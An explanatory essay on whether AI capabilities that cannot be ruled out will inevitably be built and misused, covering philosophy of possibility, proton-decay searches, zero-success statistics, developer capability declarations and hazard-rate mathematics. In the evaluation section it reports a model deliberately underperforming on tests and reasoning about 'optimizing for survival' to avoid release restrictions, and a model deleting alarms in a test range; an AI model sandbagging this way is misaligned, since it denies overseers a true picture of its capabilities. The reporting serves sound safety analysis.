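# Does Possible Mean Inevitable? Forecasting AI Capabilities and Misuse

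## What the principle says and what "possible" means

An argument from possibility is an inference from "this is possible", or from "nobody has ruled this out", to "this will happen". Forecasters often argue this way about artificial intelligence. For example, a forecaster observes that no known obstacle stops an AI system from breaking into a bank's computers unaided, and concludes that somebody will build such a system and somebody will use it to rob a bank. Philosophers call the general idea the principle of plenitude, the claim that every genuine possibility becomes real at some time.

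The AI version of the principle involves four claims: a capability is not ruled out, it is possible, some developer builds it, and someone misuses it. Each claim after the first needs a further premise to follow from the one before. Whether the capability is possible is a question of computer science and physics. Whether anyone builds it depends on money and motive, and whether anyone misuses it depends on who wants to do harm and what obstacles they face. The uncertainty compounds with each step, so a forecaster who gives each of the three steps between claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, should give the whole sequence a chance of about one half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

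The principle assumes that repetition makes a possible event inevitable. Developers keep trying and attackers keep looking, so a small chance each year should grow into a certainty. Whether it does depends on the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet.

A capability is a task that an AI system can complete under stated conditions at a stated rate of success. A system that exploits one flaw in fifty when a researcher gives it the source code therefore has a different capability from one that exploits half of them given only a network address. Misuse is the intentional use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, so an accident during a test does not count. A proof of concept is a demonstration that something can be done, usually by researchers and without real victims. It is strong evidence that something is possible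 but weak evidence of how often criminals will do it. Estimating that frequency requires a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened among all the cases in which they could have. The number of cases in which misuse could have happened is hard to establish, because newspapers report attacks but nobody counts the people who had the same tool and did nothing with it.

### Five senses of "possible"

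In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the German philosopher of technology Alfred Nordmann orders the meanings of "possible" from the logically possible to the actually real, with each sense keeping the conditions of the one before it and adding another. A perpetual motion machine is logically possible, but the laws of nature forbid it. Time travel and a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan are physically possible in his scheme, but planetary conditions and human ability rule them out. An economy run on hydrogen is technically possible, but it is not feasible as long as producing the hydrogen takes more energy than it gives back. To be feasible, or practically possible, something must fit the infrastructure, time, money, law and social attitudes of a particular world.

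The table applies these senses, along with "not ruled out", to software that finds and exploits flaws in other software without human help. The entries describe such software as a forecaster might have seen it before anyone had built any.

| Sense | Condition | The flaw-finding program |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | The description contains no contradiction | A program that finds some flaws passes. One that decides for every program whatever whether it will ever crash fails: a theorem of Alan Turing's from 1936 implies that none can exist |
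| Physically possible | The laws of nature allow it | A program that tries every input of 100 bytes fails: there are more than 10²⁴⁰ of them, against some 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. One that searches selectively passes |
| Technically possible | Methods and resources for it exist, or somebody can specify them | A developer can name the parts: a model trained on code, tools to run and inspect the target, enough computing power for the search |
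| Practically possible | It works and pays within the constraints of the actual world | The search costs less than the break-in brings in, and ends before the software's maker repairs the flaw |
| Not ruled out | The evidence someone has is compatible with it | Testers tried a model on fifty flaws, it exploited none, and they cannot say whether a better test would have ended differently |

The last row differs in kind from the others because it describes what somebody knows. Something can be compatible with everything anybody knows and still be impossible in the strictest sense. Until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, no mathematician could rule out a counterexample, even though none existed. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat something as impossible because one cannot see how it would happen. Nordmann notes that many things that really happened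 had looked improbable or even implausible beforehand. A forecaster who makes this mistake will understate what is coming.

Judging practical possibility also requires deciding how much of the present world to hold fixed. Nordmann anticipates the objection that a technology may deserve to be called "feasible" even if some kinks remain and the law would have to change. The objection has force for AI because a search that is too expensive this year may be affordable in three years, so a claim of practical possibility needs a date. The claim also needs to specify who would act, because the law constrains a company that wants to dig a tunnel much more than it constrains a burglar.

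An argument can shift between these senses of "possible" without any single sentence looking wrong. Someone might argue that nobody can rule out that the next model will exploit flaws unaided, so it is possible; that if it is possible, some laboratory will manage it; and that if a laboratory can do it, so can a criminal. "Possible" first means that testing cannot rule the capability out, then that methods exist, and finally that a criminal has the budget and skill to use them, though no new evidence has been introduced. Nordmann objects that the belief that people will do whatever they can do wipes out "a whole range of distinctions". It also skips the plausible and the probable, two stages he places between the feasible and the real. Public transport by horse-drawn bus, for example, is feasible, since it existed in the past, but nobody expects it to return.

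The kind of evidence needed also changes along the series. Logical possibility requires only a test for contradiction, plausibility requires an intelligible scenario, and probability requires experience. Hintikka's *Kant on "The Great Chain of Being"* quotes Immanuel Kant's warning that substituting the logical possibility of a concept for the real possibility of a thing can satisfy "only the simple-minded".

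### From Diodorus to Lovejoy

Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician who died around 284 BCE, held that the possible is whatever is true or will be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diodorus Cronus* uses later reports to reconstruct his argument for this view, known in antiquity as the Master Argument. Its two premises are that every past truth is necessary and that nothing impossible follows from something possible. By this reasoning, a woman who did no gymnastics as a child cannot become an Olympic gymnast. Her becoming one would imply that she had trained in childhood, which is impossible because she did not and the past cannot change. Other ancient logicians thought the argument valid but avoided its conclusion by rejecting one premise or the other.

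If Diodorus was right about what "possible" means, the principle of plenitude is true by definition, but a forecaster can't use it. An ancient commentator illustrated his definition with a journey to Corinth. It is possible for me to be in Corinth if I am there or am going to be there, and if I never go, it was never possible. A forecaster would therefore have to know whether I will go before knowing whether the trip is possible.

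Aristotle, who lived a generation or two earlier, distinguished the two notions. He wrote in the *Metaphysics* that the false and the impossible are not the same, since it may be false, but not impossible, that you are standing now. In the same chapter he warned against the reverse mistake of calling something possible when it is impossible. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. It is therefore wrong to say that the diagonal could be measured in this way but never will be. Elsewhere in the work he states that "it is not necessary that everything that is possible should exist in actuality".

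Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle held the principle without reservation. Hintikka (1966), in *Aristotelian Infinity*, argued that he accepted a restricted form, in which no genuine possibility stays unrealised through an infinity of time. Aristotle's own example of a cloak that could be cut up but wears out first seems to contradict this. Hintikka answers that the possibility of cutting the cloak ends when the cloak perishes, so the restricted principle does not cover it. Von Barandy (2013), in *How to Save Aristotle from Modal Collapse*, replies that where Aristotle equates the eternal with the necessary he is speaking of heavenly bodies, and that for cloaks and sea battles he allowed possibilities that never come about. Both readings allow that a particular cloak may never be cut, and for forecasting this matters more than who is right. Likewise, a flaw in a program is open to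 attack only until someone repairs it, and a principle about infinite time does not help predict whether an attack will come first.

In his lectures on the history of ideas, *The Great Chain of Being*, Lovejoy (1936) traced the idea to Plato's *Timaeus* and, finding that it had no proper name, called it the principle of plenitude. In his account, the idea originally rested on the goodness of Plato's maker of the world. A good being has no envy, so the maker could not deny existence to anything capable of it, and because he was also inexhaustible, the world had to be full. A modern forecaster who drops that premise has to replace it with another driving force, such as endless time, enormous numbers or human ambition, and show that it is strong enough.

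Hintikka thought Lovejoy's label, "plenitude", was misleading, because the principle only equates what is possible with what happens. It can hold because a great deal happens or because very little is possible, as Diodorus held. So the more a thinker counts as possible, the harder the principle is to maintain. An AI forecaster who treats everything not ruled out as possible is counting a great deal, including some things that are impossible, and so has little reason to expect all of it to happen.

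### The "totalitarian principle" in physics

Reasoning of this kind has a respectable record in one field, particle physics. Particle physicists like to say that everything not forbidden is compulsory, and they usually credit this "totalitarian principle" to Murray Gell-Mann. *Physics and the Totalitarian Principle* (Kragh, 2019) calls that attribution "essentially a myth". In a 1956 footnote, Gell-Mann made the narrower claim that among baryons, antibaryons and mesons (families of particles that feel the strong nuclear force), any process that no conservation law forbids does take place with appreciable probability. He called this assumption somewhat dangerous, because further laws, not yet discussed, might forbid some of the processes he supposed to be allowed. The phrase he associated with a totalitarian state was the converse of the famous saying, "Anything that is not compulsory is forbidden."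 Other physicists stated general versions of the principle in the early 1960s, including Kenneth Ford, who wrote that anything that can happen does happen.

The rule works as well as it does in physics because a few conservation laws define precisely what cannot occur, and because allowed processes have so many chances to happen. In quantum mechanics, an allowed process generally has some probability above zero, which is the same for every particle of a kind in the same state. A gram of hydrogen holds about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so an event with one chance in 10²⁰ per atom per year would happen some 6,000 times a year in that gram. The philosopher Mario Bunge, whom Kragh quotes, limited his version of the rule to "repetitive chance events", which he called likely in the long run.

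Even so, physicists have found the rule most useful in reverse, when they infer from a process's absence that some law forbids it. Around 1960 all theories predicted that a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, should decay into an electron and a photon about once for every 10,000 ordinary decays. No known law forbade this, but experimenters never saw it, and they inferred that some unknown law must forbid it. In 1962 an experiment at Brookhaven showed that there are two kinds of neutrino, not one as physicists had assumed, which explained why a decay that the known laws allowed did not appear.

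The rule has done less well as a forecast that a particular thing exists. Paul Dirac's 1931 paper predicted two particles that theory allowed, the positron and the magnetic monopole. The positron was discovered the next year, but nobody has found a monopole, despite thousands of papers on the subject.

Proton decay is the most thoroughly tested case. In the standard model of particle physics, a conservation law forbids it, but grand unified theories, which would join three of the fundamental forces into one, require it. Whether it is possible depends on which theory is true, and nobody knows. Physicists have looked for it in Super-Kamiokande, a huge tank of water under a Japanese mountain, which holds so many protons that they could detect even a very rare decay. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) covers 401 kiloton-years of observation, or about 1.3 × 10³⁵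 proton-years. If protons lived for 10³³ years on average, about 130 would have decayed during those observations, including any that the detector missed. The physicists found no significant excess over the background. They concluded, with 90 per cent confidence, that a proton takes at least 1.72 × 10³³ years on average to decay into a positron and an unseen massless particle. *Search for nucleon decay via p→νπ+ and n→νπ0* (2025) reports no signal for two other decays. A larger successor, Hyper-Kamiokande, is due to start observing in 2028, according to 岡部 (Okabe, 2026) in *2025年の東大の科学研究*, a survey of research at the University of Tokyo.

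None of this refutes the principle, because a believer can always answer that protons decay even more slowly. That is a weakness in the principle. As Kragh points out, nobody can test a claim that every possibility comes true at some time, past or future. The searches have produced a useful lower limit on the proton's lifetime, which physicists got by counting.

The reasons the rule works for particles mostly don't apply to AI forecasting. No short list of laws settles what software cannot do. Few developers can train a leading model, and unlike hydrogen atoms, they copy one another and change their plans when circumstances change. AI systems also have to be built by someone. Kragh mentions materials that bend light the opposite way from any natural substance. Victor Veselago, a Russian physicist, worked out in the late 1960s that they were possible. Apparently none existed in nature, and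 the first one appeared some forty years later because people decided to build it.

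## What follows when a capability cannot be ruled out

Testing cannot prove that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability, but enough failures can show that the model rarely succeeds under the conditions of the test. Several times since 2025, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that they could not rule out a dangerous capability in a model and would act as if the model had it.

### How a developer tries to show absence

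The usual method uses a threat model, a proxy task, elicitation, a threshold and a margin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that writes software, shows how they fit together.

A threat model describes how somebody could use the system to cause severe harm. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills. The attackers had to discover advanced exploits (ways of turning a software flaw into a break-in), run an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice.

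OpenAI could not test these skills on real victims, so it chose proxy tasks, safe exercises that require the same skills. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model breaks into a prepared machine to retrieve a hidden string of text. In CVE-Bench, a public test, it attacks copies of real web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI's own Cyber Range has 15 scenarios in which the model must work its way through an imitation network.

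Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can on a test. OpenAI gave the model common hacking tools and 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise. Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the model when it stopped without solving the challenge. In biology, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a model that refuses to answer could otherwise appear unable to answer.

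The threshold was "High" cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. A High model removes bottlenecks to large cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. No proxy task directly measures whether a model can do this, so OpenAI set a lower bar on each test, called a "canary threshold", that it expects any High model to clear.

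The gap between the canary and the real threshold serves as a margin. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also includes a margin. It requires stricter safeguards for a model that reaches a threshold and for one that Anthropic has not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it.

OpenAI describes excellent results on all three evaluations as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. A model that misses the bar on any of them is therefore not High, and OpenAI ruled out High capability in GPT-5.2-Codex because it lacked the required consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex cleared all three bars, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability this way, but the results did not show that the model had it. Some evidence still suggested that it did not, since it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks that Irregular designed.

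Even the argument that a model lacks a capability depends on the premise that severe attacks require certain skills, which OpenAI identified from incidents that happened before models of this kind existed. That premise could be false, because a model might do without one of those skills, for instance by making so many attempts that it no longer needs to be consistent. A model for which the capability is ruled out can also score almost as well on a test as one for which it is not. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI links to consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and its predecessor 87, a difference of about three runs in 102 (34 challenges with three attempts at each). The difference was larger on the Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 scenarios and its predecessor 8.

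People who report such results often drop the uncertainty. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had these capabilities, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* made the opposite mistake when it said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold, because Anthropic had said only that it did not know whether the model had passed.

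### The arithmetic of zero successes

Suppose a model has the same chance p of succeeding each time it attempts a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

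| Failed runs, with no success | Approximate bound (3/n) | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 16 | 19% | 17% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Ten failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a scenario counts as failed only when all 16 attempts fail, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios. Its true success rate on each could have been as high as 17 per cent, which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

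The bound means that any higher true rate would have produced an unbroken run of failures less than 5 per cent of the time. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies below the bound. A tester's estimate of the true rate should also depend on other evidence, such as how close the failed attempts came to succeeding and how fast earlier models improved.

### What the bound leaves out

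The calculation accounts only for bad luck in a limited number of runs. It assumes that the model performed as well as it could, with the tools an attacker would have, on the task that matters. More runs cannot correct a mistake in any of these assumptions. For example, a hundred failures under a weak set-up give a 3 per cent upper bound on the success rate for that set-up only.

Elicitation is often weak because it is expensive. Models process text in small units called tokens, and testers limit how many a model may use. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrower cyber tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 hours.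 With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take roughly 14 hours. If the success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. In earlier work, AISI found that each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so testing becomes very costly well before anyone can be sure that the rate has stopped rising.

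A test also can't include tools that don't exist yet. People keep building better software around a model after its release, and token prices fall, so an attack that is too expensive on the day of the test may become affordable later.

The model itself may underperform. OpenAI's card includes findings from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Awareness of being tested could have a similar effect. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety documents for a Google model of autumn 2026, Mowshowitz notes that this awareness had become much more common and that the evidence on its effect was mixed.

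Finally, the tasks are easier than real attacks in some ways and harder in others. The networks in OpenAI's Cyber Range are too easy to attack because they have no defenders who might notice and interrupt an intrusion. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders. Tasks can also be too hard, because designers remove weaknesses that real networks have. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex triggered too many alarms, found a key in a log that the designers had exposed by accident, used it to delete the alarms and completed the task. The model failed once OpenAI closed the loophole. The results list the scenario as a failure, although OpenAI itself called such methods "realistic but unintended tradecraft" and real networks also leak keys.

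### A failure that became a success

AISI's attack range The Last Ones shows how quickly models can go from repeated failure to success. It simulates a company network in which a model must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The steps include scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

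Before April 2026, no model had finished the 32-step range. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten runs. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after further training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed.

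There were too few runs to measure the improvement precisely. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs, but its true success rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent, not far below the 30 per cent that Mythos Preview achieved. If the three successes had been distributed at random among the two models' twenty runs, all three would have gone to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence still, because two equally good versions would split nine successes at least that unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. The average number of completed steps is better evidence of progress than the count of finished attacks, and a tester who saw it rise would have had reason to expect a finished attack before one occurred.

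Many of the earlier failures were also weak evidence of inability because the runs were too short. AISI gave two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, ten runs each with a limit of 10 million tokens per run, but no model has ever finished the range with a limit below 30 million. A model that could finish the attack with a higher limit would have produced much the same twenty failures.

AISI repeated the exercise with a harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build and had no deliberately planted route to the target. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, its successor GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. The same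 arithmetic in reverse puts GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range above 78 per cent. The median run cost $168. AISI tested these models without the safeguards that the public versions have, so the results do not show what a customer could get them to do.

None of this shows how the models would fare against an alert security team. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could successfully attack well-defended systems, because the test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

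### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them, but that the company saw a growing risk that models released soon afterwards would. The safeguards include filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so copying a file as large as the model would take a thief a long time.

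Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. An absence of attacks after the release could not settle whether it was, because the filters might have worked or the model might have been unable to help anyway. A randomised trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, which used models of that period, is a better guide than a record of incidents. Findings about newer models don't settle the question either, partly because the models are different and partly because the rules have changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

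OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, an assistant that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools. The company treated it as High capability in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the assistant could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the assistant to refuse suspicious requests and set up systems to flag others for expert review, as Fortune (2025) reported. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on a blog that analyses AI companies' safety claims, said that the system performed much like earlier models such as o3. If so, OpenAI greatly increased its precautions for a small change in capability, and it was either too lax with the earlier models or stricter than necessary with the new one.

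The evidence on biology has remained mixed since then. In February 2026, every model in OpenAI's comparison scored below the median expert on questions about repairing laboratory protocols but above the median expert on virology questions. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capability and no distinct jump. The tests have become more elaborate. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model plans and carries out simulated work on the DNA of harmless organisms. This test is still a proxy, because a simulation cannot show whether a novice would succeed with real cells in a real lab.

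In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity but expected models to cross it "in the near future". Three months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, which triggered monitoring of conversations, penalties for accounts that repeatedly sought harmful help, and identity checks for people who often used the model's riskier abilities. Later testing did not confirm that the model could automate whole attacks. AISI gave it five runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a test network without defenders, and it finished none of them. Five failures still allow a success rate of up to 45 per cent, and The Last Ones does not test the automated discovery of important flaws, which is the other route to a High rating.

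Astra is the clearest case because a positive finding followed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability, the level above High, in Astra, which was still under development. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including training, for risky actions.

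On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI delayed parts of the release and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

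It is easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because one working attack proves that the model can carry out that attack, however many others failed. But the definition of Critical requires working attacks on "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to generalise from a browser and an operating system. Evidence from a related model supports that generalisation. BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers using the specialised GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rates Critical, found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

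Developers have continued to make such declarations. Mowshowitz notes that Google, in its safety summary for Gemini 4 Argon, could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model High in AI self-improvement. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had been able to rule out that level for GPT-5.3-Codex.

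### Is "not ruled out" a good enough reason to act?

The main argument for acting early is that certainty may come too late. In 2025, Fortune quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without strong safeguards, even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, called the decision to use safeguards an example of the caution that new technologies require. Astra also supports acting early, because if OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent 25 days developing a Critical model under security rules that it already considered too weak.

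Safeguards also take time to get right. Anthropic gave this as a reason for activating ASL-3 before it was sure it needed to. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra is a later example. With the separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that screen orders for dangerous DNA. SecureBio reported this before release, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

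Critics can reply that a developer can almost always say it "cannot rule out" something. A warning that comes with every model gives no information about any particular one. Suppose one model in five is dangerous and every dangerous model gets the warning. If 30 per cent of harmless models get it too, a model with the warning has about a 45 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 20 per cent without that information. If 90 per cent of harmless models get it, the chance rises only to about 22 per cent.

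Biology comes close to the second case. OpenAI repeated its sentence about lacking "definitive evidence" almost word for word for GPT-5, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Customers can learn from the rating which safeguards to expect, but it no longer helps them tell one new model from another. Ratings in other fields still do. OpenAI placed two models below High in cybersecurity within months of treating a third as High, and when it released two GPT-6.2 models on the same day, it rated only Astra High in self-improvement. So it is possible for a test to meet the standard.

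Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a declaration has had the promised effect. The *ChatGPT Agent* post called OpenAI's standard for securing High models vague and said a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". False alarms also cause problems. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including some by people defending their own networks and some with no obvious connection to security.

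On balance, the record supports acting on "not ruled out" when the developer has tested seriously, the safeguards are reversible and a later test could change the decision. Anthropic met the last condition in principle when it said what finding might lead it to lift the ASL-3 protections. When every new model gets the same rating, a developer can make the ratings useful again by testing for the next level up. OpenAI did this in biology, where its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical.

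## When repeated chances make an event nearly certain

An unlikely event can become nearly certain if it has enough chances to happen. If a model can break into only one network in a hundred, a criminal who uses it against several hundred will probably get into at least one. Forecasters apply the same reasoning to the whole world when they argue that if there is some chance every year that somebody misuses an AI system to cause a disaster, a disaster must eventually happen. Mathematicians have worked out the exact conditions under which this conclusion follows, and the longest debate over whether the real world meets them has been about nuclear war.

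### From one trial to many

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it happens at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance that the event happens at least once is 9.6 per cent over 10 years, 63 per cent over 100 years and 99.3 per cent over 500. People often add up the yearly chances instead, which is roughly right only while the total is small. Adding gives 10 per cent over 10 years, close to the correct 9.6, but 100 per cent over 100 years, when the correct figure is 63.

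The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, an essay from the 1980s, compares nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with a 600-chambered revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as with a six-chambered one, but still has a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month. The extra chambers only delay the death. Similarly, an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has an even chance of happening within 69 years, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance has an even chance within 693. Hellman thought that every small war and every false alarm pulled the trigger again, and the United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. He concluded that these small chances made nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century. His later teaching notes, *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012), calculate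 that a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century.

Inevitability depends on four assumptions: p is above zero, it does not shrink too fast, the trials are independent, and there are enough of them. If p is zero, the event will never happen, no matter how many trials there are. For example, if protons cannot decay, the physicists at Super-Kamiokande will never see one decay, however long they watch.

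The trials can also run out. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each month of breaking in through a particular flaw, and the software's maker then has a 10 per cent chance of repairing it before the next month. If p is the attacker's monthly chance of success and q is the monthly chance of a repair, the probability that the attacker ever gets in, even with no deadline, is p/(p + q − pq), or about 9 per cent here. The chance that someone will ever break into some program somewhere is higher, because programmers keep writing new flaws and the trials continue.

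### Hazards that fall and hazards that rise

Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly chances (1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on) add up to 2 per cent. The chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the probability that the event ever happens is at most 2 per cent, and works out to about 1.99 per cent.

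An event can remain unlikely over all time if its yearly risk falls fast enough, which campaigners for the abolition of nuclear weapons sometimes overlook. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) reports their argument that even if we halve the risk every year, we can never get it to zero. That is true, but if the risk starts at 1 per cent, the total for all time is only about 2 per cent. The article quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total for all time is about 5 per cent.

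Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, worked out the general case. If the yearly probability of war falls by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting value. If the yearly probability does not fall, or if the proportional reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate, the eventual probability approaches 1. Suppose governments cut a 1 per cent yearly probability by 20 per cent in the first year, 16 per cent in the second and 12.8 per cent in the third, with each cut four-fifths of the one before. The yearly probability then levels off at about 0.35 per cent, which still makes war certain in the long run.

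Hellman claimed that cutting the world's 50,000 nuclear weapons by half would not change the inevitability of nuclear war. He is right if the cut halves the hazard permanently but only once, because that only doubles the expected wait. Halving the hazard every year would change the outcome. However, no government can guarantee that its successors will reduce a risk by a fifth every year for centuries, so the 5 per cent figure describes what sustained effort could achieve and is a poor prediction of what will happen.

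A hazard can also rise over time, and a forecaster who assumes it is constant will then understate the danger. If the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year and doubles every year, the chance of at least one event in ten years is 72 per cent. Holding the first year's figure fixed would give a chance of only 1 per cent. The jump in finished attacks on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, suggests that AI capabilities may sometimes improve this fast.

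### How fast is too fast?

Two theorems named after the mathematicians Émile Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli make this distinction precise. Let E₁, E₂, E₃, … be a sequence of events, and let P(Eₙ) be the probability of Eₙ.

The first Borel–Cantelli lemma applies when the probabilities add up to a finite number. With probability 1, only finitely many of the events then happen:

If Σ P(Eₙ) < ∞, then P(Eₙ happens for infinitely many n) = 0.

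The second applies when the probabilities add up to infinity and the events are independent. With probability 1, infinitely many of them then happen:

If Σ P(Eₙ) = ∞ and the Eₙ are independent, then P(Eₙ happens for infinitely many n) = 1.

Only the second lemma requires the events to be independent, and it would be false without that condition. For example, if a fair coin is tossed once and every Eₙ is the event that it lands heads, the probabilities add up to infinity, but there is a 50 per cent chance that none of the events happens.

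A forecaster usually wants to know whether a disaster will happen at least once, and the hazard rate is more convenient for this. The hazard in year n, hₙ, is the probability that the disaster happens that year given that it hasn't happened before. The probability that it ever happens is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…. If no single hazard equals 1, this probability is 1 exactly when the hazards add up to infinity. Because each hazard is conditional on no earlier disaster, the formula holds even if the years influence one another.

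An event can be certain to happen eventually even if its yearly hazard keeps shrinking, as long as the hazards add up to infinity. This is the case if the hazard is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on. But it would take about 7 × 10²⁹ years for the event to have an even chance of having happened, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

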